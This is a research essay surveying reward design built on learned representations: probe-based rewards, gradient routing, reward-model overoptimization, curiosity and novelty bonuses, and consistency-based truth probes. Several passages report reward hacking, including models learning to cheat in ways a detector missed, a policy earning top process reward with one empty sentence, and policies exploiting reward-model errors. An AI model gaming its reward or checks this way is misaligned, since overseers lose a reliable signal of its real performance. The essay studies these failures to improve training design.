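One commenter on the essay about compassion suggested that the brain's readout may be robust because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful for many other things. Byrnes replied that this usefulness protects only the model, not its link to the reward. He gave an example that he allows may be controversial, saying that many autistic adults find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn unconscious ways to avoid triggering it, but still understand when someone is angry with them.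 A refit probe would find that knowledge even though the original readout had stopped responding.

Thoughts can also trigger a reward without a corresponding event in the world. According to *Social drives 2*, people get a faint reward from imagining that their friends approve of them, and Byrnes would not be surprised if some did this 10,000 times a day. He regards the habit as more than a simple malfunction because he thinks it produces pride in acting well, a motive that doesn't depend on distant results and so doesn't directly lead to long-term scheming.

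Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all, since it is so easy to look away. He explains this partly by the pleasure people take in seeing themselves as compassionate, and partly by anxiety, which keeps their attention on a problem whether or not they want to think about it. This suggests giving an artificial agent a process that controls some of its attention and that its value function cannot override.

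### Doubts about the brain and about language models

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors trained on them, but calls his specific account of compassion speculative and oversimplified at best. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says the work needs experimental data "to ground the armchair hypothesizing". His account relies on neurons that would mark another person as a friend or an enemy, which nobody has yet identified. One commenter found such a scheme believable for tasks like moving an object, but doubted that the brain has one for caring about other people's mental states.

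Beren Millidge proposed in 2023 that empathy instead arises from learned reward models, without any special mechanism. Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta, so a response to one's own pain need not carry over to someone else's. If Millidge is right, the human case is much weaker evidence that an agent needs a readout of other people's welfare in its reward.

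The University of Southern California reports that participants in one of its experiments began to care more about someone after that person's joy had become linked to a reward for the participants. The effect was subtle, but it persisted after the rewards stopped. The result doesn't settle the dispute. Byrnes's theory also allows people to learn whom to care about, though the persistence fits less well with his claim that people promptly unlearn desires that no longer predict reward.

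An engineer could build an agent with separate beliefs and desires even if the brain works differently. But the main evidence that such a design can produce lasting concern for others is human compassion, which shows partial success at best.

The difficulty comes earlier for language models because they lack the brain's separate storage and updating of beliefs and desires, which Byrnes calls a "huge disanalogy" between the two. Ordinary reinforcement learning can change the same weights that encode a language model's knowledge, so a probe used in the reward has no protected world model to read. In the 2023 comments on his plan, Byrnes guessed that language models would plateau and that other methods would replace them before AI became capable enough to threaten humanity. Frontier systems are still language models, now trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning, so the proposal's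 relevance to them depends on whether someone can create the missing separation, which a commenter on the compassion essay called the crux.

### Gradient routing as a substitute

Another commenter suggested gradient routing, a training method that restricts which weights an update may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In the version that masks weights directly, the rule is

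change in θᵢ = −η·mᵢ(x)·gᵢ

where gᵢ is the ordinary gradient for weight i and mᵢ(x) is usually 0 or 1. A mask of 0 protects that weight from example x. The network still uses all its weights to compute its output, so the mask affects only what it learns.

The experiment closest to Byrnes's concern used a five-by-five grid with two goals, a diamond square and a ghost square. Cloud and colleagues wanted an agent that went to the diamond, but the reward distinguished the two goals in only some episodes. The agent could see which squares were under oversight. They gave the policy two modules, one for each goal. After an episode with oversight, the update changed only the module for the goal the agent had reached. After other episodes, it changed the whole network as usual. After training, they used only the diamond module.

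With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as conventionally trained agents with six times as much. An agent trained on the reward alone learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ones without it. Cloud and colleagues attribute their result to what they call absorption, in which a module that has learned a behaviour from the labelled episodes also produces it in unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less need to learn it. They describe the setting as simplistic and note that the method works only if the network still behaves coherently with a module removed.

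The grid experiment separates goals from each other, but each module still learns its own mixture of knowledge and motivation. The commenter proposed applying the gradient from a probe-based reward only to "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs". The commenter added that such parameters may not exist in a language model, and that creating them might reduce performance too much. It is also unclear whether developers would have to impose the split during pretraining or could find it afterwards.

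If any "desire" weights sit in a layer before the probe, updating them changes the probe's input activations, even when every "belief" weight is fixed. Putting all the desire weights after the probe would prevent this within a single token. But the model's later activations also depend on the text it has already written, so a change in its desires would still affect the probe's input through that text, much as a person's desires affect their beliefs through what they choose to read.

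The related gradient-routing research agenda *Selective modularity* suggests sending updates from different kinds of reward to different parts of a network, so that developers can later adjust each motivation separately. It also suggests using a linear probe to determine where an update goes. According to the agenda, the structures most useful for safety may worsen models' fit to their training data too much. Knowledge, at least, seems possible to localize in language models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to place dangerous knowledge in modules that developers can switch off.

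No published experiment seems to use gradient routing to keep a probe-based reward from changing a model's beliefs. The closest is by Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained language models on tasks whose flawed reward could be earned by cheating, and used a detector that missed some of the cheating. When they made the detector's output part of the reward, the models learned to cheat in ways it missed.

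Instead, Ward and colleagues added two sets of new neurons to Qwen3-8B and used the detector only to choose which set to update. Flagged outputs updated only the first set, and other outputs updated both. They also trained the second set alone on tasks where cheating was impossible. After they deleted the first set at the end of training, cheating of all kinds fell nearly to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model on a version of the task that offered no way to cheat. Deleting the first set was not enough without the selective updates, since the model still cheated about 22% of the time when every output had updated both sets.

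This supports the general idea of using an imperfect detector to decide where in a model learning happens, rather than what reward the model gets. Byrnes's design needs something else, because its readout is part of the reward. The detector also judged outputs rather than activations, and the routing separated wanted from unwanted behaviour rather than beliefs from desires. Ward and colleagues froze the model's original weights, but this did not create a protected store of beliefs, because they added new neurons at every layer and training could still change the activations that a probe would read.

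## Reward models built on a language model's representations

Byrnes's agent is hypothetical, but developers have for years trained language models with rewards computed from learned representations. Most reward models used to train chatbots are pretrained language models with a new final layer that outputs a score. Researchers have measured in some detail the effects of optimizing a policy heavily against these reward models.

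### The head and its loss

A language model ends by multiplying its final activations by a large matrix, which gives a score for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this matrix with a single weight vector u, called the reward head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

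r(x, y) = u·h(x, y)

where h is the activation vector after the network has processed the prompt and the whole answer. This is the formula for a linear probe without the constant and the sigmoid.

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one people chose. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the sigmoid. The loss is 0.69 if the two answers score the same, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A well-calibrated concept probe's score of 0.9 can mean a 90% chance that a claim is invented, but a reward of 0.9 means nothing until another answer's reward stands beside it.

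Razin and colleagues also work out how one training step affects an answer outside the training data. If only u changes and the rest of the network stays fixed, that answer's reward changes by

η·g·h·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

where h is the answer's own activation vector, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is largest when the head ranks the training pair wrongly. An answer therefore gains if its activations resemble the chosen answer's more than the rejected one's, whatever words it uses.

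To test this, they trained reward models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, then paraphrased the answers. Reward models with a head ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. A rival design, which computes the reward from the probability that the language model gives to the answer, ranked every pair correctly in the original wording but only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs. The head's advantage was limited to changes of wording. When the subject changed, such as from general chat to mathematics, the rival design did about as well or better.

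Developers usually train a reward model's whole network along with its head, so the activations can change to fit the labels, whereas a concept probe has to use the existing representation. The reward model is also trained to predict preferences, which mix accuracy with tone, length and anything else the annotators liked. Once trained, it is usually kept frozen while it reads the text it scores, like the copy of Gemma that Prasad and colleagues used.

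### How much optimization a reward model can take

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before its real quality suffers. Human judgments were too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and recorded the gold model's score.

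They used two kinds of optimization, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so no weights change. For both methods, they measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 when picking from 1,000 answers and 3.2 when picking from 60,000.

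The gold score first rose and then fell. The curves they fitted have two constants, α for the initial benefit and β for the harm that builds up with distance. The peaks follow by calculus:

| Method | Gain in gold score | Distance at the peak | Gain at the peak | Distance at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | 2 times the peak distance |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | e^(α/β − 1) | β·e^(α/β − 1) | About 2.7 times the peak distance |

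Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaked higher and at a greater distance with larger reward models, because β fell smoothly as the reward model grew while α stayed nearly the same. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger policies gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this depended on their settings.

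These results come from GPT-3-era models, and the gold model captures none of the errors that human annotators make. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that the curves might break down for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

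Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The best of n random answers is then about s·√(2 log n) better than average, and picking it uses a KL of about log n. A policy with a KL budget of K can therefore gain at most s·√(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the quality of any others. Even perfect use of the data cannot do better than picking the best of those 2M. The smaller limit applies, so the gain grows roughly as

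√min(log M, K)

Once K passes log M, further optimization mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. Plain log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest reward model), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the formula holds, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 12%. They selected and reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

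### Scoring each step of a solution

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, for example by applying the head to the activations at the end of each step. This is meant to make it harder for a policy to get a high score with bad reasoning. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest. The only reward came from a process reward model.

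With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to write only one cheerful sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. Qwen's model is designed to find the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward, so a response earned a high reward if it made no mathematical claims and therefore had no wrong step.

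To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers had the trained policy solve new problems, then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but correct reasoning can't explain most of it, because accuracy had barely changed during training.

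A test before training would not have revealed the problem with style. Rephrasing ordinary solutions usually changed the score from Skywork's larger, 7-billion-parameter version by less than 0.1. Training produced a style that affected the score much more than the variations in the test set did.

This was a hard case for any reward, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. The same process reward models might do less harm on problems the policy can often solve.

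### Rewards already present in a language model

Some researchers look for a reward in what a language model already computes, without training a new head on preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, start from the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. They prove that the logits of a model trained to predict text already solve one version of this problem. The reward for adding token a to the text s, which produces the longer text s′, is

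α·log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where π is the model's probability for the token, α is a scaling constant, and V is a value computed from the logits. Over a whole answer, each V(s′) cancels the V(s) of the next token. What remains is

α·log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so ranking answers by this reward is the same as ranking them by their probability under the model.

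This makes the result less surprising than the claim that every language model contains a hidden "generalist reward model". It also shows the weakness, since a model can assign a higher probability to a common falsehood than to a rarely stated truth. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the proof assumes near-optimal expert training data, and web text is far from that. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a model could amplify its own biases this way.

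Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward identified the better of two answers 70.2% of the time on the RM-Bench test, about the same as the best trained reward model in the comparison. It scored 84.7% on chat but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using rewards from a frozen copy of itself, which raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. According to their theory, repeating the process would add nothing, because the trained policy is already the best one for the reward computed from its own logits. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar token-by-token reward from a fine-tuned model, but measures it relative to a baseline.

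Others look for reward information in the activations. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that reward classifiers work well on the internal representations of ordinary language models such as Llama and Mistral. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* measures how many neurons such a classifier needs, where a neuron means one number in the activation vector. It trains a small two-layer probe to predict, at each token, whether the model's final answer will be correct. The loss pulls each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual result. The paper then removes the inputs the probe weights least and finds that fewer than 1% of the neurons predict success about as well as all of them. It calls these "value neurons" and also identifies "dopamine neurons", which track whether the latest paragraph made success more or less likely.

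Setting the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one early layer at a time cut a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Removing random neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. The comparison between tasks covered only one layer, where removing value neurons damaged reasoning but changed scores on two factual recall tests by less than four points.

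The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing those could do damage regardless of what they represent. In one layer, removing neurons chosen by a method that takes activation size into account lowered the model's score by 27 points. The word "reward" is an analogy, because the neurons predict success. The paper uses them to estimate confidence and to guide a search through possible solutions. Neither use changes the model's weights, so the paper doesn't show whether the neurons would stay accurate if a policy were trained on them.

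### Which features a reward model uses

A reward head has thousands of weights, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, so the weights themselves are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses an activation vector x as a short list of features. In one common version,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec·z + b

The matrix W_enc computes a strength for each of many thousands of features. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then approximately reconstructs x from those few features, and b is a learned offset. Training reduces the squared difference between x and the reconstruction x̂. Since only a few features can be active for each input, a feature tends to respond to something recognizable. Training determines the features, and people or another language model name them afterwards by looking at the texts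 that activate them.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model on such features. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations halfway through a Llama-3 model, threw away the layers above, and put the reward head on the features:

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

The autoencoder stayed frozen while the head and the lower layers were trained on preference pairs. Each reward is a sum of contributions from features that GPT-4o could describe. For example, a feature for derogatory language has a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations has a positive weight. Multiplying the weight of a safety feature raised the rewards for safe answers to safety prompts and left other rewards almost unchanged.

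The design did not reduce accuracy. The version built from half of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while the best other model in the comparison scored 72.5. The score fell to 68.4 when an untrained layer of the same size replaced the autoencoder.

However, a feature can activate on text that doesn't fit its name. The "ethical considerations" feature, for example, activates on the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so a policy could collect that part of the reward by ending every answer politely. Developers could find such a cue by reading the feature's activating examples and then lower the feature's weight, whereas with an ordinary reward head they would have trouble finding it before a policy exploited it.

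In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study what small language models had learned from preference training. Probes on the autoencoders' outputs distinguished text deserving positive feedback from text deserving negative feedback at least 99.8% of the time. In a separate experiment, the models were trained with a reward that gave each word its own sentiment score. The probes usually got the sign of a word's score right, but their ranking of the words had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. This may be because the models had not learned the finer distinctions. Whatever the cause, reinforcement learning often has to choose among similar answers to the same prompt, and near-perfect accuracy on clear contrasts is little guarantee of ranking such answers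 well.

### What this predicts for small probes

A linear probe on a frozen network is the same kind of function as a reward head, and a policy can exploit its errors in the same way. It is therefore reasonable to expect that real quality will rise, peak and then fall as a policy trains against the probe. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark result suggests that using a middle layer isn't a handicap in itself, although they tuned the layers below the head, which are normally kept frozen when training a probe.

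The location of the peak is much harder to predict. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the whole reward model, but a probe may have only a few thousand weights of its own while reading the activations of a network with 12 billion. Their curves don't indicate whether a probe should behave like a tiny reward model or a huge one. The law for preference data doesn't transfer directly either, because it is based on the number of comparisons between answers, while a probe for invented claims is trained on separate labels for each claim.

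Collecting new labels during training may help more than starting with a larger set. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing the reward model k times, each time using new labels for the policy's latest outputs, would add β·d·log k to the final gold score if α and β stayed constant. The same reasoning supports refitting a probe on the policy's latest outputs.

A narrow concept is easier to check than a general preference. During training, developers can fact-check a sample of the policy's claims, plot the true error rate against the probe's score, and stop training when the two diverge. But a narrow reward leaves out everything else that makes an answer good, so a policy could end up claiming almost nothing, like the one in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment that wrote a single empty sentence.

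Results from reward models are least informative about probes that read the policy's own activations, because in every training run described here the reward came from a fixed network and no gradient passed through that network into the policy.

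## Curiosity rewards computed from an agent's own predictions

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for reaching situations that its own model of the world predicted badly. This needs no human labels, because the agent's next observation shows how wrong the prediction was. The reward changes as the model learns. Familiar situations stop earning reward, which encourages the agent to go somewhere new. Curiosity rewards help most when ordinary rewards are rare. For example, an agent that moves at random through a large maze may never reach the goal, and then training has no success to reinforce.

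### Features learned from actions

The simplest version predicts every pixel of the next image. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the weakness of this approach with leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the agent keeps earning reward for watching the leaves even though they make no difference to it. Pathak and colleagues wanted features that covered only what the agent controls and what can affect it.

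Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module has three parts:

- The encoder turns an image s into a feature vector φ(s).
- The inverse model takes φ(s) and φ(s′), the features before and after a step, and predicts which action a the agent took.
- The forward model takes φ(s) and a, and predicts the next features, φ̂(s′).

The reward is the forward model's error:

(η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where η sets the scale. If the forward model predicts (0.4, 0.2) and the actual features are (1, 0), the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. With η = 1, the reward is 0.20.

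Training an encoder to identify actions does not push it to represent the leaves. This training also rules out a trivial solution, in which every image gets the same features and the forward model is always right. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) points out that the encoder receives gradients only from the inverse model's loss, and that the policy has a separate encoder. The reward therefore affects the features it depends on, but only indirectly, because the policy determines which experiences the encoder trains on.

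Pathak and colleagues tested the Intrinsic Curiosity Module on a nine-room map in the game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, ordinary training never succeeded, while training with the module always did. At 350 steps, training with the module succeeded in two thirds of the runs. When white noise covered 40% of the image, the module still got a perfect score at 270 steps, but the version that predicted pixels did much worse. In Super Mario Bros., an agent with no reward except curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying early limited how much of the game it saw.

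### A fixed random target

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced predicting the next image with an easier problem. They gave a target network f random weights and froze it, then trained a second network, the predictor f̂, to reproduce the target's output on the images x that the agent encountered. The reward was the remaining error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The target's outputs are arbitrary, but the predictor matches them well only on images similar to those it has trained on, so the error measures how unfamiliar an image is.

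Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar examples, random outcomes, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. A fixed target removes the error from random outcomes, because the same image always produces the same output. A predictor that could in principle copy the target removes the error from missing information or capacity.

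They tested the method on Atari games where points are hard to find. The comparison method used the same setup but predicted random features of the next image, so its reward was a forward-prediction error, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

| Average final score | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | 3,906 |
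| Forward-prediction error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 3,371 |
| No curiosity reward | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 3,426 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 3,351 |

The best earlier result on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state was 3,700. Random network distillation made little difference on a fifth game, Solaris, and no method found any positive reward on a sixth, Pitfall.

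On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent did worse with the forward-prediction reward than with no curiosity reward. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The setup randomly repeated some of its actions, so at the boundary it was impossible to predict which room the next step would end in, and the prediction error there never went away.

### The noisy television

This is a real case of the noisy-television problem, a thought experiment about an agent that finds a screen full of static and never leaves. If a fair coin toss sets a feature to 0 or 1, the best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. The squared error stays at 0.25, so with η = 1 the agent receives a reward of 0.125 for every toss, however long it trains. It might receive 2 for its first visit to an unexplored room, but that reward falls towards zero as the forward model learns the room. Training removes only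 the learnable part of the error, so in the long run the agent gets more reward from noise than from anything it can learn to predict.

The readout is still accurate here, since the prediction is wrong. But surprise no longer indicates experience that the agent could learn from, which is what the developers wanted.

In Pathak and colleagues' test, the agent's actions did not affect the static, so the encoder could ignore it. In a companion paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with features learned from actions and with fixed random features, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Because a change of picture shows that the agent used the remote control, representing the screen helps an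 encoder identify the agent's actions. Learning φ from actions can therefore let through noise that the agent causes, even though it filters out noise that the agent cannot influence.

Random network distillation has a different weakness, because its target is a fixed function of the image but the image itself can be random. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows that a screen with new random pixels on every visit endlessly supplies unfamiliar input. A television with ten fixed channels would soon stop producing reward, because the predictor would learn all ten.

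A more direct remedy is to reward progress instead of error. The coin's error is 0.25 both before and after training, so it produces no reward. Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding progress in 1991, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) builds its exploration method on the idea. Progress is hard to measure, however. *Curiosity-Critic* tested an early formula in a world where some cells were predictable and others random. The formula estimated improvement from single samples, so random cells still produced spurious reward. The world model ended with an average error of 2.94, worse than the 2.35 from moving at random. The paper's own method, which uses a learned critic, brought the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner than the early formula.

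*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates how much of the prediction error comes from randomness, so that the reward can exclude that part. In 2025, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still described the problem as open.

### Features that change during training

In the companion study, Burda and colleagues also examined whether it matters that a learned encoder keeps changing. They argued that good features should be compact, contain everything important and stay stable. Features learned during training are not stable, so the forward model's prediction targets keep changing, and a familiar scene can produce a large error just because its features have shifted. Training the encoder first and then freezing it would require representative images of the whole game, which the agent can get only by exploring.

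"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game's score only to evaluate them. Agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with features learned from actions, and in 70% with a frozen random encoder. The learned features outperformed the random ones in 55% of the games, so their drift during training did little harm, but learning them also brought little benefit. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment.

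The two kinds of features differed more clearly when agents trained on the first level of Super Mario Bros. moved to new levels. Both helped on a level that looked similar, but only the learned features helped on one with a different colour scheme. Burda and colleagues caution that this result needs testing in many more environments.

The learned features probably stayed useful because they had their own training objective, which used the action the agent had just taken as a correct label at every step. Byrnes's brain-like agent also trains its world model separately from the reward. But a concept probe on a policy's activations usually has neither that separation nor fresh labels.

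High scores also depend partly on game design. Designers tend to put points where a player sees something new, so an agent seeking novelty collects them by accident. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity-trained agents did worse than agents playing at random. When both players in a game of Pong were trained on curiosity, their rallies grew so long that the game emulator broke and began cycling through background colours at random.

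### Novelty rewards for language models

In language-model training, researchers have returned to curiosity rewards for a different purpose, to keep a model's answers varied. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to answer well on the first attempt, but it often makes the answers more alike. For mathematics, researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. When k is large, pass@k can be lower after ordinary training than before it.

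*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai et al., 2025) adapts the Intrinsic Curiosity Module to text. A small network predicts how the last-layer activations of a frozen copy of the starting model will change when the policy adds a token. The network's error is added to the reward model's score as a bonus, unless the policy chose its most likely token, in which case the bonus is zero. On a summarization task, the method raised the share of distinct word sequences in Gemma-2B's outputs from 0.21 to 0.28, while the reward model's score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95. The same reward model was used in training, so the higher score could reflect over-optimization, but GPT-4 also preferred the new models' answers on a separate benchmark.

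Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare each answer with the others to the same prompt. They average the model's last-layer activations over an answer to get a vector h, and give the bonus

hᵀ·Σ⁻¹·h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over all the answers

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. For example, if λ is 1 and three answers have h = (1, 0) while a fourth has h = (0, 1), then Σ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal. The three similar answers each get a bonus of 1/4, and the unusual one gets 1/2. On the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, Qwen-2.5-7B trained with this bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the ordinarily trained model did with 256.

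Text has no equivalent of the static-filled screen, because adding a known token to a known text always gives the same result. But the model can produce its own noise, and Burda and colleagues had warned in their larger study that an agent that causes randomness can reward itself without making progress. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that training became unstable when every rollout could earn a novelty bonus, since the model could collect it by writing "novel garbage". Tuyls and colleagues saw a related problem without any training. Their measure usually helped to pick a varied set of answers for checking, but not when they sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. They suspect that the measure rated incoherent answers as novel. It also either didn't help the weakest models or made their results worse.

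Developers have tried several safeguards. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards answers that the policy considers improbable, but caps this bonus at a fraction of the main reward and reduces it during training. The method raised Qwen3-4B's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6. Without the gradual reduction, the average stayed at 48.2. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus only for correct answers and measures surprise with a frozen model. According to the paper, a standard based on the current policy would drift towards whatever the policy already did well.

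Punjwani and Goldblum also give a bonus only for correct answers, but they apply random network distillation to the activations of the policy being trained. The target network is fixed, but the activations it receives change with every update, so some of the measured novelty could come from this drift instead of new solutions. Even though only correct answers earned the bonus, adding it directly to ordinary training slightly lowered mathematics scores and pushed general abilities below the starting model's level. With a very strong bonus, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 23.6 different final answers to each AIME problem, up from 8.9 before training, although each problem has only one correct answer.

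Their solution is to train a separate "explorer" with the bonus and never deploy it. They take the explorer's correct solutions, remove those that are too long or repetitive, and keep the shortest one for each problem. A second copy of the model learns from at most 500 of these per round, then trains on correctness alone. For Qwen3-4B, the results on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
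|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 62.6% |
| Correctness reward plus novelty bonus | 62.2% |
| Correctness reward only, four times as many steps | 63.6% |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 66.5% |

The novelty signal helped find solutions but was harmful when included in the reward for the model that developers would keep. A verifier filtered the discoveries before they reached that model, and such a filter is much harder to build for a concept that no program can check.

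### Surprise and concepts about the world

Surprise is defined here as the model's prediction error, so the training program can measure it correctly by comparing the prediction with the outcome, without interpreting either one. Whether a claim is true, or whether a person is suffering, depends on facts outside the network, so a probe for truth can be wrong. If the probe scores a false claim as true, the next token does not reveal the mistake, and further training will not correct it unless someone supplies new labels.

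*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) comes closer to a concept of this kind by rewarding a language model for learning about a user's beliefs, preferences and personality during a conversation. However, a surprising reply may reveal nothing about these traits, and a model can become more confident in a mistaken picture of the user. The model's predictions alone cannot show whether its picture has become more accurate, because that depends on what the user is actually like.

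## Training on a language model's own consistency and confidence

A curious agent can check its prediction against its next observation, but a language model has no such check on its answers. Some researchers therefore compare a model's judgments with each other, measuring whether its answers are logically consistent, how confident it is, or how often it gives the same answer when it retries a question. These signals are easy to collect, and researchers can use them even when human labels may be wrong.

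### Looking for truth through consistency

A clear-cut statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this property to fit a truth probe without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and x⁻, which ends in "No". A frozen language model processes both. A linear probe converts the activations for each text into a probability p that the text is true, and the program adjusts the probe to minimize

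[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

averaged over all the questions. The consistency term on the left penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. On its own it would let the probe answer 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term on the right pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
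| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

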